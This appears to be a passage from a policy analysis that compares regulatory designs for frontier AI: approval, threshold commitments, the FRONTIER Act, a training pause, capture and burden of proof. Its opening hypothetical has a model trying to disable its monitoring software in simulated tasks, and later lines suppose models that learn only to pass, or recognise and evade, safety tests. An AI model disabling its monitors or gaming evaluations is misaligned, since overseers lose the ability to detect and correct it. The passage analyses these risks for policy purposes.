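Suppose a developer is training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Near the end of training, its testers give the model 200 simulated tasks, and in six of them the model tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The developer thinks two more months of training would fix this.

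Under an approval scheme, the requirements might allow no such attempts, so the developer could not release the model. The developer could spend the two months, repeat the experiment and reapply. The regulator would then have to judge whether the model had improved or had only learned to pass that experiment.

Under an if-then commitment, what a developer must do depends on a threshold. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of tasks. If the developer's threshold is 5%, the release goes ahead, but if it is 2%, the developer must add safeguards or stop.

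The FRONTIER Act would probably not stop this model either. Six attempts in a simulation are worrying but hardly show that a catastrophe is imminent. The outside verifier would report the weakness and recommend a remedy while the developer kept working. The Secretary could step in if the model had also escaped and attacked a hospital's computers. Even then, the order could suspend only part of the work and let the developer do the two months of corrective training.

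H.R. 10538 would have prevented the test, because the developer could not have started such a large run during the pause. If the pause began when the run was nearly complete, the developer would have to stop and could not do the corrective training, since the pause also covers modifying and fine-tuning. That does no harm if the model stays switched off, but a pause that left a faulty model in use and forbade repairing it would make people less safe. Once the rules were ready, the developer would need the department's approval, and the case would continue much as it does under the approval scheme.

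The burden of proof matters most when tests are unreliable. Suppose developers build 100 models, of which five are dangerous. A test fails four of the dangerous models, but also ten safe ones. A regulator that requires models to pass the test releases 85 safe models and one dangerous one. Now suppose the regulator must instead prove that a model is dangerous in order to stop it, and stops only two dangerous models and, wrongly, one safe one. It then releases 94 safe models and three dangerous ones. Requiring a pass therefore blocks two more dangerous models and nine more safe ones, which is worthwhile if a dangerous model does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

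A pause blocks all 100 models. Compared with approval, it gives up 85 safe models to stop one dangerous one, so it is better only if the harm from a dangerous model is more than 85 times the benefit of a safe one. If the dangerous models could recognise the test and only one of the five failed it, approval would release the other four. The pause would then be better once the harm was about 21 times the benefit. The harm could easily reach either multiple if a model might kill millions of people, but not easily if it might help with fraud.

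### Approval that becomes routine

A regulator that has approved 50 models without an accident may look less closely at the next one. Applicants also have a reason to present each product as a small change from the last. American regulators clear most of the medical devices they review because the new device is similar enough to one already on sale. In 2010 a manufacturer recalled an artificial hip that had reached the American market this way, after about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

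AI approval would be vulnerable to the same argument. If each model is 20% more capable than the last one approved, ten approvals in a row allow a sixfold increase, although no reviewer saw a large step. A regulator can guard against this by comparing some models with a fixed standard instead of with their predecessors.

As another safeguard, the FRONTIER Act would hold its outside verifiers accountable for their results. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. But the verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and there could be fewer than ten large developers that need assessments. A verifier might therefore worry more about losing one of these customers than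 about a catastrophe that will probably never happen.

### An agency that serves the wrong interest

Aircraft certification, the model for *Certified Safe*, can also fail when the regulator relies on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing played down new software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both airlines were foreign, so the American safety record does not include these deaths. The FAA relied on Boeing because Boeing had more engineers and knew the aircraft better, and AI regulators would be in the same position with AI companies.

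Capture is dangerous under every design, but its form varies. A captured approval agency grants permission too easily, while a captured official with a power to suspend can do nothing. Inaction is harder to see because, unlike an approval, it leaves no document that someone can later criticise. Under the FRONTIER Act the decision belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who serves the president and does not need the agreement of the official in charge of AI security. A Secretary in an administration that wants faster AI development might never use the power.

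Agencies can also be too strict. A drug regulator gets more complaints for approving a harmful medicine than for delaying a good one, because the victims of the harmful medicine can be identified, while patients who die waiting rarely know that the good one would have saved them. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure and refuse some models worth having. People who think an AI catastrophe would be permanent may see this bias as an advantage.

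### Temporary pauses that last

A temporary limit can outlive its purpose if nobody has to meet its condition. In 1976 California forbade new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. No company has started building one there since. The state could not meet the condition itself, and the federal government had little reason to act quickly for California's sake.

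The pause in H.R. 10538 depends on officials who might not hurry either. Congress could refuse to fund the new department, or a president could leave its posts empty. But AI companies would lose so much money during a pause that they would press officials hard to issue the rules. The virus researchers had far less influence, yet the first pause on their work ended after three years.

Congress could add a deadline after which the pause would end whether or not the rules were ready. But companies that would otherwise gain by helping the department finish the rules would then gain if it failed, and they could use lawsuits and lobbying to delay the rules until the deadline passed. Congress could instead copy the FRONTIER Act's final orders and let the pause lapse every 90 days unless officials renew it on fresh evidence, but a new department with few staff would struggle to produce that evidence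 four times a year.

The condition could also be one that developers can meet. An airline can replace the fixed limits on its pilots' hours by showing that its own system is at least as safe. A pause on training could similarly end for each developer once it proved that it could contain its models. Developers would then have a reason to fund the research that the pause was meant to allow. But before the first application arrived, the government would have to hire officials who could tell a good proof from a bad one.
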